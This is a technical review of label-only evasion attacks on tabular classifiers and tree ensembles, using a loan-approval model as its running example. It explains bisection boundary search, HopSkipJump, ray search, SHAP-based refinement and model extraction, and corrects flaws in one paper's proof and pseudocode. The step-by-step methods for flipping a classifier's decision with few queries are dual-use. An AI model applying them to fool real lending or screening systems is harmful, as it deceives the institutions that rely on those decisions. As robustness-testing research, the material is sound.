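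The tester can query a few evenly spaced records before bisecting, or bisect from several references and keep the best result. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from 20 random records with the wrong label and bisects from each. With one query to check each starting record and six to bisect from it, that would take 140 queries.

Categories such as "fixed-term" and "permanent" have no midpoint, so the tester can lay out a path of valid records, with positions from 0 at the original to 1 at the reference. Numeric columns change in proportion to the position, and each category switches at a position the tester has chosen in advance, such as 0.5 for employment type. The tester then bisects on the position. If the label changes exactly where employment type switches, the two ends of the search interval will still differ in employment type,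 however small the tolerance τ is. This means that employment type alone flips the decision for an applicant with those other values.

Whole-number features limit how small a useful tolerance can be. Suppose the two ends have 3 and 4 credit accounts and are otherwise the same. Their average, 3.5, rounds to 4, which the tester has already queried. A program that averages the rounded records and stops only when the gap is below 1 will repeat this step forever. If it bisects the position along the path instead, the gap in position keeps halving, and the program can reuse the stored label without another query. In the Balance Scale data, where every feature runs from 1 to 5, two queries are enough to find a crossing along any single feature.

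Each tree in a tree ensemble compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box in feature space. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ensemble's prediction is constant within any region where one box from each tree overlaps. The decision boundary is therefore stepped, made of flat faces that each lie at a threshold of a single feature. Bisection works well here because it uses only labels and doesn't need gradients.

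The steps cause more trouble when a search starts from the first crossing and looks for a record closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three small trees and two features. Their starting record is at (3, 2), the corner of its box, and moving either feature just past the edge loses the new label. A search that changes one feature at a time therefore stops there, even though closer records exist elsewhere. A search that follows the boundary can also get stuck, because it sometimes has to move further from the original before it can reach a closer record. Finding the closest record with the new label is NP-complete for a tree ensemble, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

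### The search in SHAP space

Kazoom and colleagues try to avoid the problem of mixed columns by replacing each record with a list of its absolute SHAP values:

Φ(x) = [|SHAP(x₁)|, …, |SHAP(x_d)|]

Φ represents every column as numbers on the same scale, whether the column holds an income or a job type. According to the paper, the search bisects "in Φ-space" and stops when the distance between Φ(u) and Φ(v) is at most τ.

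A midpoint in that space is a list of attributions, but a classifier accepts only records. To submit the midpoint, the tester would need a record with exactly those attributions, and there may be none. In a tree ensemble, for example, SHAP values change in jumps, so many lists between two existing ones match no record. The paper's pseudocode instead averages the records themselves and uses Φ only to decide when to stop. It has no step that corrects the average into a valid record, so the problem with categorical features recurs.

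The stopping test can end the search too early. In a simple model that adds up the effects of its features, the SHAP value of income is a weight times the difference from average income. Suppose the average is €3,000 and the two ends differ only in income, at €2,000 and €4,000. Their SHAP values have opposite signs but the same size, so the distance in Φ-space is zero and the search stops with the two records €2,000 apart.

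The stopping rule can also fail to end the search. A record's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output for that record and a baseline output. If the tester computes them from labels alone, coded as 0 and 1, this total jumps by 1 at the decision boundary. Two records on either side of the boundary will then usually have clearly different SHAP values, even if their incomes are a cent apart. If τ is smaller than that difference, further bisection does not help. The paper's estimate that the number of steps grows with log(1/τ) assumes that the gap in Φ-space shrinks steadily, which it does in neither example.

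The stopping test also needs an attribution for each new endpoint. Six bisection steps require seven attributions, one for each new record and one for the original endpoint that the first step keeps. If each attribution took 200 model queries, the test would add 1,400 queries to a search that otherwise needs 6. Kazoom and colleagues count a constant number of queries per step and omit those used for attributions.

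A workable version uses no attributions at this stage:

1. Set a = 0 and b = 1, the path positions of the original and the reference.
2. Build the record at m = (a + b)/2. Move the numeric columns, set the categories, round the whole numbers and recompute any column that a formula defines.
3. If the search has already labelled an identical record, reuse that label. Otherwise, spend one query.
4. If the label is the old one, set a = m. If it is the wanted one, set b = m.
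5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until b − a ≤ τ, then return the record at b.

Here τ is a fraction of the path, so a τ of 1/50 corresponds to narrowing a gap from 50 to 1, which again takes at most 6 queries. Attributions are not needed until refinement.

### Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ray search

Earlier label-only attacks keep searching after they first cross the decision boundary, and they don't use a feature ranking. Researchers developed these attacks on images, where a classifier may have 150,000 inputs and changing them one at a time would take far too many queries.

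In the Boundary Attack's random walk, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction and scale the move to a fraction δ of the current distance from the original.
2. Adjust the move so that the distance from the original stays the same, and query the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step of relative size ε towards the original and query again. Keep the new record if the label is still wrong.

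The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack reduces δ. It also reduces ε when too many inward steps fail, and it has converged when ε approaches zero. The attack wastes most of its queries because a rejected move doesn't influence the next direction.

HopSkipJump uses the rejected moves too. Chen and colleagues repeat three steps:

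1. Bisect between the current record and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Make B small trial moves in random directions u₁ to u_B, and record φ = +1 for each move that gets the wanted label and −1 for each that doesn't. Estimate the boundary's normal, the direction that leads straight away from it into the wanted class.
3. Move along the estimated normal, halving the step until the record has the wanted label, and return to step 1.

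The estimate is a weighted sum of the trial directions:

normal ≈ 1/(B − 1) × Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the B answers. Directions that led to the wanted label pull the estimate towards them, and the others push it away. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number. The gain over the random walk was large. On one image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56 for HopSkipJump and 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.13 and 0.27.

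The proof that HopSkipJump converges assumes a smooth boundary, and it only establishes convergence to a point where small moves along the boundary no longer reduce the distance to the original input. A tree ensemble's boundary is not smooth. On one of its flat faces, the estimated normal points along a single column, which is correct for that face but gives no information about what lies past the next threshold.

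Rounding features to whole numbers can make the estimated normal zero. Chen and colleagues set the length of the trial moves to the distance from the original record divided by the number of features. In the Balance Scale data, with four features and a distance of 2, the trial moves have length 0.5. No feature can then change by more than 0.5, so rounding returns almost every trial to the record it started from. The classifier gives the same label each time, so each φ_b − φ̄ is zero, and so is the estimated normal. HopSkipJump still succeeded every time in Cartella and colleagues' rounded runs on German Credit, but success required only a changed label, which the attack's starting record already had.

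Ray search asks how far the boundary lies in a given direction θ from the original and looks for the direction with the shortest distance:

f(θ) = the smallest distance along θ at which the label changes

Measuring the distance f(θ) takes a full bisection, so the early versions needed many queries. Sign-OPT uses fewer by testing each slightly tilted direction with one record, placed along that direction at the old distance f(θ). If the classifier gives this record the new label, the boundary is closer in that direction. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random tilts, combines the results into one change of direction and then measures the new distance.

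RayS allows only directions in which every feature moves by the same amount, up or down. It starts with all features moving up, reverses half of them at a time, then a quarter and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. A later method, ADBA, avoids many of the bisections by comparing two reversals at the current distance. Neither suits a loan application well. Both change every column, although the tester would usually prefer to change two or three, and both group the columns by their arbitrary order in the table.

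### Gains since December 2025

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) adds momentum to ray search. Its method, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of earlier changes of direction and tests the point where the search seems to be heading. Compared with Sign-OPT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ARS-OPT reduced the average distance after 10,000 queries from 25.27 to 12.99 in targeted attacks on one classifier. In untargeted attacks on another, it increased the distance from 8.79 to 9.30, so momentum alone does not always help.

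A second version uses surrogate models to guide its search. With two surrogates, it reduced the distance from 8.79 to 3.05. An older ray search with the same two surrogates had already reached 3.12, so almost all the improvement came from the surrogates. Momentum made more difference early on. After 2,000 queries, the distance was 9.91 with momentum and 13.42 without it.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported gains with far fewer queries. They choose the starting direction without any queries, using the patterns of coarse and fine detail in the image, and then reverse groups of pixels that follow those patterns. With at most 50 queries per image, they changed the label of 55.0% of 200 ImageNet images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. At 5,000 queries, both methods reached 100%.

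Both papers report tests only on images, so their results don't show whether momentum helps on tables. It could in principle help when a table has many numeric columns. The method of Liu and colleagues is less promising for tables because it depends on neighbouring pixels behaving alike, and adjacent columns, such as income and age, need not affect the model's output in similar ways.

### How close these attacks come on trees

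Zhang and colleagues measured how far two of the older methods end up from the true minimum. They attacked boosted tree ensembles trained with XGBoost and computed that minimum exactly with a slow solver that requires access to the model's internals. The figures below are averages of the largest change to any one feature, with every feature scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Exact minimum | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
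|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Forest Cover Type | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 0.014 | 0.117 | 0.195 |

On the two small medical tables, both attacks found changes at most about 50% larger than the minimum. On Forest Cover Type, HopSkipJump's changes were 2.6 times as large as necessary, and on the digits they were more than 8 times as large. The solver was so slow that the exact figures for the last three datasets come from only 50 records each, which makes those ratios approximate. The experiment also let every feature take any value, without enforcing the rules of a valid set.

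A tester who reports the result of a label-only search as the smallest change that flips a tree ensemble's prediction may therefore make the model look considerably more robust than it is. The model's owner can check this with Zhang and colleagues' attack, which reads the trees directly from the model file. On Forest Cover Type, it found changes averaging 0.032, about 14% above the exact minimum, in 0.04 seconds per record, while the exact solver took 10 minutes.

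## Getting attribution weights and checking whether they help

Before refinement starts, the tester has to decide which feature of the boundary record to move first. Kazoom and colleagues use their SHAP ranking to decide. If the service doesn't supply attribution weights, the tester has to compute them with queries that could have been used to try more moves. Computing them is worthwhile only if it saves more queries than it uses.

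### Shapley values

SHAP values are based on Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the features. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for a record and its output for a baseline. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

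Here d is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the record's values and all the others have baseline values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the effect of switching feature i from its baseline value to the record's value. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching feature i when the features switch one by one in random order.

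Suppose the classifier refuses an application with an income of €2,900, a loan of €12,000 and 4 credit accounts. The boundary record has an income of €3,400, a loan of €11,000 and 3 accounts, and gets "approve". "Approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, and the original application is the baseline. There are eight ways to mix the two records, and suppose the classifier approves only the mixes that have the higher income and at least one of the other two changes. The three features can switch in six different orders. Switching income brings the approval in four of them, and switching the loan amount and the number of accounts each bring it in one. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for income and 1/6 for each of the other two features.

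They add up to 1, the difference between the two outputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues call this property completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The tester already has labels for two of the eight mixes, so the calculation takes six more label queries. With 20 differing features, there would be more than a million mixes.

The baseline has a large effect on the weights, and for refinement the original record is a better choice than SHAP's usual sample of training rows. Averaging over training rows can give age a large weight, even though the applicant's age is the same in both records and refinement can't change it. If the baseline is the original record, any feature with the same value in both records gets a weight of exactly zero, so the weights cover only the features that refinement can change. Each mix also needs only one model evaluation, instead of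 one for every sampled row.

### KernelSHAP and LIME

Because the number of mixes doubles with each feature, programs usually estimate the weights from a sample. Two common methods are KernelSHAP and LIME. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, describe both as regressions that minimise:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is an altered version of the record, f(z) is the classifier's output for it, and g is a linear model with one coefficient per feature. The coefficients become the attribution weights. The methods differ mainly in π(z), which sets how much each altered record counts. If a mix keeps k of the record's d values, KernelSHAP uses:

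π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With five features, a mix that keeps one or four values counts 0.2, and a mix that keeps two or three counts 0.067. With every possible mix, this regression returns the exact Shapley values, and with a sample it returns an estimate.

LIME gives more weight to altered records that are closer to the one it explains. On tables, it first divides each numeric column into bins, by default four, cut at the quartiles of a background dataset. The attribution weight for a numeric column therefore applies to a range, such as "income between €2,400 and €3,100".

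Many of the sampled rows will be invalid. Amich and Eshete describe a version that sets randomly chosen features to 0, which for the lender could mean an applicant aged 0. A mix that takes card debt from one record and total debt from the other breaks the sum rule. The classifier will still return an answer for these rows, but the answer reveals little about how the classifier treats real applicants. The tester should switch the four employment columns together and recompute total debt before submitting each mix.

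Estimates also vary from run to run. When Amich and Eshete ran SHAP 100 times on the same digit image, the weights differed by about 1% on average.

### Four sources of weights

| Source | Access it assumes | What the weights describe |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own explanations | The service returns weights with its answers | The classifier, relative to a baseline the service chose |
| Sampled probabilities | A probability with each label | The classifier's score |
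| Sampled labels | Labels only | Where the label changes among the sampled rows |
| A surrogate | Labels, and enough rows to train on | The surrogate |

Explanations from the service are the easiest to get, but a tester who uses them is no longer running a label-only test. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose private data. They note that "black-box" can describe a service that returns only labels or one that returns full gradients. They also ask researchers to report whether a query count refers to requests or to model evaluations, since one explanation may require many evaluations on the server.

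A tester who gets probabilities can run KernelSHAP or LIME directly. Either method also works with labels coded as 0 and 1, as in the loan example, but the record should be close to the decision boundary. If an applicant is so far from approval that every sampled row gets "refuse", every weight is zero. This is another reason to run the boundary search first.

With a surrogate, the tester collects labels from the classifier once and can then compute any number of attributions without further queries. If the surrogate is a tree ensemble, TreeSHAP can quickly calculate SHAP values from its trees. (An owner with full access could run TreeSHAP on the real model.) However, a surrogate can agree with the classifier on nearly every row and still rely on different features. In the lender's table, total debt and mortgage debt rise and fall together for most applicants, so one surrogate may split mainly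 on total debt and another on mortgage debt, and both may predict equally well.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, where retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed changed which feature had the largest SHAP value. According to the paper, gradient-boosted trees overweight the dominant one of two correlated features by a factor of 1/(1 − sρ²), where ρ is their correlation and s is the share of the signal that each tree captures. If s is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, the factor is about 1.7. The tester can check for instability by training several surrogates on the same labelled rows with different seeds, which takes no extra queries. If the rankings disagree, none of them is a good guide to the classifier.

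### A weight gives no direction and no threshold

For a model with one feature, output f(x) = x and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value at x = 1 is f(1) − f(0) = 1. If the model is instead f(x) = −x, with the same baseline, the Shapley value at x = −1 is f(−1) − f(0) = 1. The weight is the same in both cases, but raising x increases the first model's output and lowers the second's, so the tester can't tell from the weight which way to move x.

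Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. (Linear means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.) The result applies to classes of models flexible enough to take many shapes between the record and the baseline, as most neural networks are. Two such models can have identical attributions and opposite slopes at the record, so no rule based on the attributions alone is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at whether raising a feature raises the output. A feature with a weight of zero can also still affect the output.

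The theorem covers the worst case over a class of models, so SHAP may do better on a particular one. If the tester knows the model is linear, dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact slope. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly around the record to measure directly how its output changes.

Kazoom and colleagues claim the opposite for models such as random forests, which have no useful gradient. Their proposition is that changing the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value gives a valid update direction:

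xᵢ(new) = xᵢ + α × sign(φᵢ)

With α = 0.1, this rule changes the first one-feature model's input from x = 1 to 1.1, which raises its output from 1 to 1.1. It changes the second model's input from x = −1 to −0.9, which lowers its output from 1 to 0.9. Whether the attacker wants a higher or a lower output, the rule moves one of the two outputs in the wrong direction.

The rule fails on trees in the same way. Suppose one tree outputs 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and a second outputs 1 when x is below −0.5 and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of x is 1 for the first tree at x = 1 and for the second at x = −1, so the rule raises x in both cases. Repeated steps eventually change the second tree's output but never the first's.

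The rule can even move the same feature in opposite directions for different inputs to one model. Suppose a linear model's approval score rises with income and the average income is €3,000. An applicant who earns €2,900 has a negative SHAP value for income, so the rule lowers their income. It raises the income of an applicant who earns €3,100, although a higher income would bring both applicants closer to approval.

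One step of the proof is wrong. Kazoom and colleagues claim that, by the definition of Shapley values, perturbing the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value changes the expected output most. But a Shapley value measures the effect of switching a feature from its baseline value to its present value, averaged over many mixes of baseline and present values for the other features. It doesn't limit how much a small step from the present value can change the output.

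For the same reason, a weight doesn't show where a feature's threshold lies. Suppose a model adds 3 risk points for a monthly income below €5,000 and 1 point for four or more credit accounts, and refuses anyone with 4 points. An applicant with an income of €2,900 and four accounts is refused. Relative to a baseline applicant with no points, the Shapley values are 3 for income and 1 for accounts. To be approved, the applicant would have to either earn another €2,100 a month or close one account, so by far the easier change is to the feature with the smaller weight.

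Dyrmishi and colleagues describe FIGA, which selects features by how well they separate the classes and moves them according to the difference between class averages. If approved applicants earn more on average, FIGA would raise income. It needs labelled rows but no attributions, although its direction can be wrong for an individual applicant. *MISLEAD* (2024) combines SHAP with a binary search for the smallest change that evades the classifier. The search supplies the threshold that the weights lack, but Dyrmishi and colleagues report that MISLEAD takes its direction from the SHAP values, so the counterexample applies to it as well.

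Refinement doesn't have the direction problem, because it always moves a feature towards its original value. Kazoom and colleagues' method could therefore work even though their proposition is false, but it needs the weights to put the features in a good order.

### Copying a model with ranked or random features

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of a ranking. They studied model extraction, in which an attacker queries a classifier and trains a surrogate to copy it. They started with Autolycus, an existing attack that requests an explanation of a row, changes the three features with the largest weights one at a time, and submits the changed rows. They then replaced those three features with three random ones and left everything else the same.

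They tested six public tables and five kinds of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they retrained the target on ten different splits of the data. The budget was 1,000 queries, or 100 for the smallest table. They measured fidelity, the share of held-out rows on which the surrogate and the target agree.

| Change to the attack | Mean effect on fidelity, in points | 95% interval | Range over the 30 combinations |
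|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP ranking instead of random choice | −0.16 | −1.77 to +1.35 | −11.2 to +9.8 |
| LIME ranking instead of random choice | −0.64 | −2.53 to +1.18 | −15.4 to +7.7 |
| Steps from LIME's bin edges instead of the current value | +6.66 | +2.70 to +11.14 | −10.2 to +40.9 |

On average, neither ranking did better than chance, but the results varied widely. On a mushroom dataset, SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points when the target was a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points when the target was logistic regression. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which targets the ranking would help with. Their setup also favored the ranking, because the explanations came with the predictions and used no extra queries. If getting explanations had used queries, the ranked attack would have had fewer left.

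The bin edges helped mostly on tables with continuous features. Without them, the attack moved a feature one unit up or down from its current value. For monthly income, that is a €1 change, which rarely has any effect. Starting from the edge of a quartile moves the feature much further. On a table about crops, using bin edges raised fidelity by 15 to 41 points.

LIME's default bin edges are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker can estimate them from similar data. Magara and colleagues repeated the test with edges computed from the attacker's own rows, using the 12 combinations in which bin edges had clearly helped. The attacker's edges did as well as the service's, and were ahead by 0.71 points on average. For some of the crop models, one row per class was enough to match the service's edges. The service's edges had a clear advantage, of 5.41 points, only when the attacker's rows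 covered fewer than half of the classes. A model owner has the training data and can compute the quartiles without querying the model. The quartiles are useful candidate values to try, but the tester still has to query the classifier to find its actual thresholds.

These experiments tested copying a model, which is a different task from evading it. To copy a classifier, an attacker needs informative queries from all over the feature space, and using a ranking to choose the same few features repeatedly may leave large regions unexplored. Refinement changes one record at a time, so concentrating on a few features could help. The attacker in these experiments also received probabilities, not only labels. Magara and colleagues note that they did not test other uses of attributions, such as setting the size of each change. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a ranking helps automatically,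 but it does not show whether one helps refinement.

### Evidence from evasion attacks

Amich and Eshete found that explanations helped evasion. They attacked eight models: seven that detect malicious Windows programs and one that reads handwritten digits. Their basic attack on the malware models changed features one after another until the label became "benign". On the digits, it added random noise to the background. The guided version used LIME or SHAP to find the features that supported the correct label and changed only those. The models' average accuracy was 21.5% under the basic attack and 8.1% under the guided one. The extra drop ranged from less than half a percentage point for one neural network to 29 points for a tree ensemble.

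The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that a ranking would help refinement on a loan table. Amich and Eshete used only the sign of each weight, treating every feature with a positive weight as a candidate. In five of the eight models, every feature recorded only whether a program showed some behaviour. A yes-or-no feature has just one other value, so the attacker doesn't have to choose which direction to change it. Amich and Eshete think this explains why accuracy fell to zero on four of those models.

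Their attacker knows the features but not the model. They set aside a quarter of one dataset, 10,000 programs, to train the substitute model used for the explanations. They report no query counts for the attack or the explanations. For the digits they used SHAP's Deep Explainer, which needs access to a neural network's internals. Unless they ran it on a substitute, that test required more access than their attacker was supposed to have.

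Weights computed before a change can also be a poor guide to each feature's role after it, and refinement makes many changes in a row. The guided attack on a random forest changed only features that supported the correct label beforehand. When Amich and Eshete computed weights for the altered records, on average 51% of the changed features still supported that label, even though the attack had reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

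Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024), in *XSUB*, tried a method closer to using a reference record. They replaced the most important pixels of an image with the most important pixels of an image from another class. Swapping one pixel succeeded on 10.3% of small photographs. Multiplying the change by 100 raised the success rate to 79.6%, but a change that large pushes a pixel far outside its normal range. They did not compare important pixels with random ones, so some or all of the effect may come from the size of the change. They describe the total number of queries to the model and the explainer as constant.

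Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, warn that explanations can act as side channels for attackers. Magara and colleagues cite them for the finding that feature-importance explanations can reduce how many queries evasion needs. This helps an attacker when someone else has already computed the explanation. A tester who sees only labels would have to use extra queries to compute the weights, which could cancel the saving.

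The content of the explanation also matters. Oksuz and colleagues report an extraction experiment in which 10 gradient queries achieved the same 95% accuracy as 1,000 label queries. A gradient gives the direction of change for every feature, so a SHAP ranking may not save as many queries.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that successful attacks on the same tree ensemble tend to change the same few features, which is a different reason to think that order matters. Their method attacks a first batch of records, counts how often each feature changes, and limits later attacks to the features that changed most often. It tests whether the selected features are enough and adds more if they aren't.

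Across ten datasets, with both random forests and XGBoost models, the selected set contained 19.1% of the features on average. Attacks limited to that set missed only 6.4% of the records that an unrestricted search could change. They ran 7.7 times as fast on average, but Cascioli and colleagues did not measure the number of queries. Their attacks also required access to the whole ensemble, which a label-only tester does not have.

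The method uses no attributions. If the same features keep recurring, a tester could learn one feature order from earlier records and reuse it instead of computing new weights for each applicant. The benefit may be small on a loan table with, for example, 20 features, where 19.1% of the features would be about four. The datasets in this study had 33 to 784 features.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares attribution with other feature orders inside the two-stage attack. Kazoom and colleagues credit the SHAP ranking with making their attack efficient, but they report no runs with a different order. Oksuz and colleagues state the principle that such a test should follow. The right baseline for an attack that uses explanations is the same attacker with the same knowledge and query budget, but no explanations. For refinement, this gives:

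gain = D(without weights, Q) − D(with weights, Q)

where D is the distance that remains between the original record and the final one, and Q is the query budget. A positive gain means that the weights brought the attack closer to the original.

The experiment would run the boundary search once for each original record and save the boundary record. Four versions of refinement would then start from that same record, with the same step size, validity rules and stopping rule:

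| Version | Feature order | Attribution queries |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | By Shapley values, computed from labels for each record | Counted in Q |
| Free attribution | The same order | Not counted |
| Random | Shuffled, with 20 repeats per record | None |
| Fixed | One order for all records, chosen in advance | None for the test records |

Cascioli and colleagues' method could produce the fixed order from a separate batch of records. The results should include the number of queries used on that batch, and that number should be divided among the records that benefit from the order.

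Suppose the budget is 100 queries, the boundary search uses 8 and attribution uses 50. The attribution version has 42 queries left for refinement, while the random version has 92. If attribution beats the random order only when its 50 queries aren't counted, the weights are useful but take too many queries to estimate from labels. They would still help an attacker who gets explanations from the service. If the fixed order does as well as attribution with its queries uncounted, there is no need to compute weights for each record.

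The success rate would not distinguish the versions, because every version starts from a record that already has the wanted label. Kazoom and colleagues weight their distance by SHAP values, so changes to the features that their ranking moves first count most, which would favour the attribution version. Giving each feature a fixed weight avoids this. Recording the distance after every query would also show whether one order is better early on and another catches up later.

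The random version is essential. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, an optimised attack on TabICL had a high success rate, but at the larger sizes random noise fooled the model almost as often. Without that comparison, the optimisation would have seemed to contribute much more than it did. Oksuz and colleagues give a similar example from attacks on training-data privacy. One attack ranked pixels with seven explanation methods and did very well, but a version without explanations also beat the older attacks by a wide margin.

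The experiment would need several tables and several kinds of model, because the effect of SHAP ranking in Magara and colleagues' test ranged from −11.2 to +9.8 points. The tables should also have different numbers of features. If a boundary record differs from the original in three features, there are only six orders in which to refine them, so even a perfect ranking could save very few queries. With 20 differing features, a poor order could use up the query budget before refinement reached the features that matter most.

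## Moving the features: order, step size and stopping

Refinement starts from the boundary record, which already has the wanted label, and brings it closer to the original. Kazoom and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. For each feature, compute cⱼ = |φⱼ(x) − φⱼ(x′)|, the difference between its attribution in the original record x and in the current record x′.
2. Choose the feature with the largest difference.
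3. Move that feature one step of size α back towards the original.
4. Query the new record. Keep the move if the record still has the wanted label, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until every feature is "saturated" or the distance from the original is at most ε.

Because of step 4, a bad ranking can waste queries but can't lose the wanted label. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels of an image, calculates how much such a check can matter. In its example, with 1,024 pixels and 20 of them changed at a time, an attack that keeps every uninformed change succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A search that keeps only the random changes that reduce the model's loss needs about 300 steps. Refinement doesn't need access to the loss, which it lacks, because every move is towards the original. Every kept move therefore reduces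 the distance, provided the distance gives each feature a fixed weight.

Kazoom and colleagues don't define "saturated" in step 5. If the tester undoes a move, the record is the same as before, so steps 1 to 3 choose the same feature and move again, and the loop never ends unless the tester has a rule for setting features aside.

Step 1 also needs new attributions after every kept move. Kazoom and colleagues give K × d as the maximum number of queries for refinement, where d is the number of features and K is the maximum number of updates per feature. Like their count for the boundary search, this maximum leaves out attribution queries.

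### The printed pseudocode

Algorithm 2, the paper's pseudocode for the full attack, describes a different method. It returns as soon as a query gives a changed label, but it starts from a boundary record whose label has already changed. The first move that keeps the changed label therefore ends the run, with one feature moved by one step. If a move fails, the algorithm marks the feature as saturated and never tries it again.

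The size of the step is also wrong, because the algorithm adds a difference between attributions to a feature's value:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + α(φⱼ(x′) − φⱼ(x))

If the attributions for income differ by 0.67 between the two records and α = 0.1, the step changes monthly income by 0.067, or about 7 cents. The step can also move a feature away from its original value. For example, if the boundary record has 3 credit accounts, with an attribution of +0.1 towards approval, and the original has 4, with an attribution of −0.1, the step should raise the value from 3 towards 4. But the attribution difference is −0.2, so the step lowers the value to 2.98.

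The rule in the paper's main text avoids mixing units by moving the attribution itself a fraction α of the way back. But, as with midpoints in SHAP space, there may be no value with exactly that attribution. It is simpler to move the value:

x′ⱼ ← x′ⱼ + α(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

With this rule, α is the fraction of the remaining gap that one step closes.

Algorithm 2 makes more sense as an attack that starts at the original record and moves away from it, since such an attack should stop at the first changed label. Kazoom and colleagues describe this kind of attack in their overview, which says the method changes an input until the model misclassifies it or ten iterations have passed. They seem to have combined two methods without reconciling them. Their targeted variant has a similar problem, because it prioritizes edits that bring the record's attributions closer to the target class's average, which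 could move the record further from the original.

Kazoom and colleagues withdrew the preprint on 23 November 2025 with the comment "Paper revision". They gave no other reason, so it isn't clear whether they meant to correct the pseudocode.

### Which feature to move first

The attack can start with the feature that has the largest attribution difference, to try to undo the most influential changes, or with the smallest, to remove changes that the new label doesn't depend on. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two orders end at different records.

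Suppose a loan classifier refuses any applicant who has problem A and also has either problem B or both C and D. Problem E has no effect. The original applicant has all five problems, and the boundary record has none. The Shapley values computed from labels are 7/12 for A, 3/12 for B, 1/12 each for C and D, and 0 for E.

The largest-first order puts A back, and the label stays "approve" because B, C and D have not been put back yet. It then tries B, C, D and E in turn and has to undo B and D, so the result differs from the original in those two features. The smallest-first order puts back E, C, D and B without losing the approval and fails only at A, so its result differs from the original in A alone.

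Albini and colleagues call A "necessary", meaning that restoring it would lose the new label. In their own example, however, restoring A alone keeps the new label. Restoring the feature with the largest weight first goes wrong here because it gives up the one change that would have been enough. When a feature really is necessary, this order usually just wastes a query. In the earlier example where every approved mix included the higher income, income had the largest weight, and an attempt to restore it fully would have failed.

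Which result is better depends on the distance. Kazoom and colleagues use

d(x, x′)² = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², with wⱼ = |SHAP(xⱼ)|

If each problem is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the Shapley values above are the weights, changing B and D gives a squared distance of 4/12, while changing A gives 7/12. Largest first therefore gives the smaller distance but changes more features. Changing E adds nothing to the distance because its weight is zero, so a tester who uses this distance should also report how many features changed.

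Kazoom and colleagues use the same weights in both stages of the attack, with conflicting effects. The boundary search chooses influential features more often and is supposed to change them more. The distance measure then penalizes those changes most, and refinement tries to undo them first. Changing influential features can flip a label quickly, and avoiding them can make a change look small, but one set of weights can't do both at once.

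LowProFool, which Ballet and colleagues introduced in 2019, pursues the second aim. It uses the model's gradients to look for a change that flips the label, and its distance measure gives important features more weight, which steers the change towards less important ones. According to *TabAttackBench* (2025), it measures importance by the absolute correlation of each numeric feature, and it aims to keep a human reviewer from noticing the change. Djilani and colleagues describe the important features as those that domain experts consider important. These could differ from the features that correlation picks out. For example, a loan officer may always check the purpose of a loan, even if it has little correlation with repayment.

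Changing unimportant features doesn't guarantee an inconspicuous record. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets. Of the three attacks with no fixed limit on the size of the change, LowProFool produced the most noticeable records, and it tended to make larger changes than the other two to features with a narrow distribution. If nearly every applicant has the same value in a column, even a small change there can stand out, even if the column matters little to the prediction.

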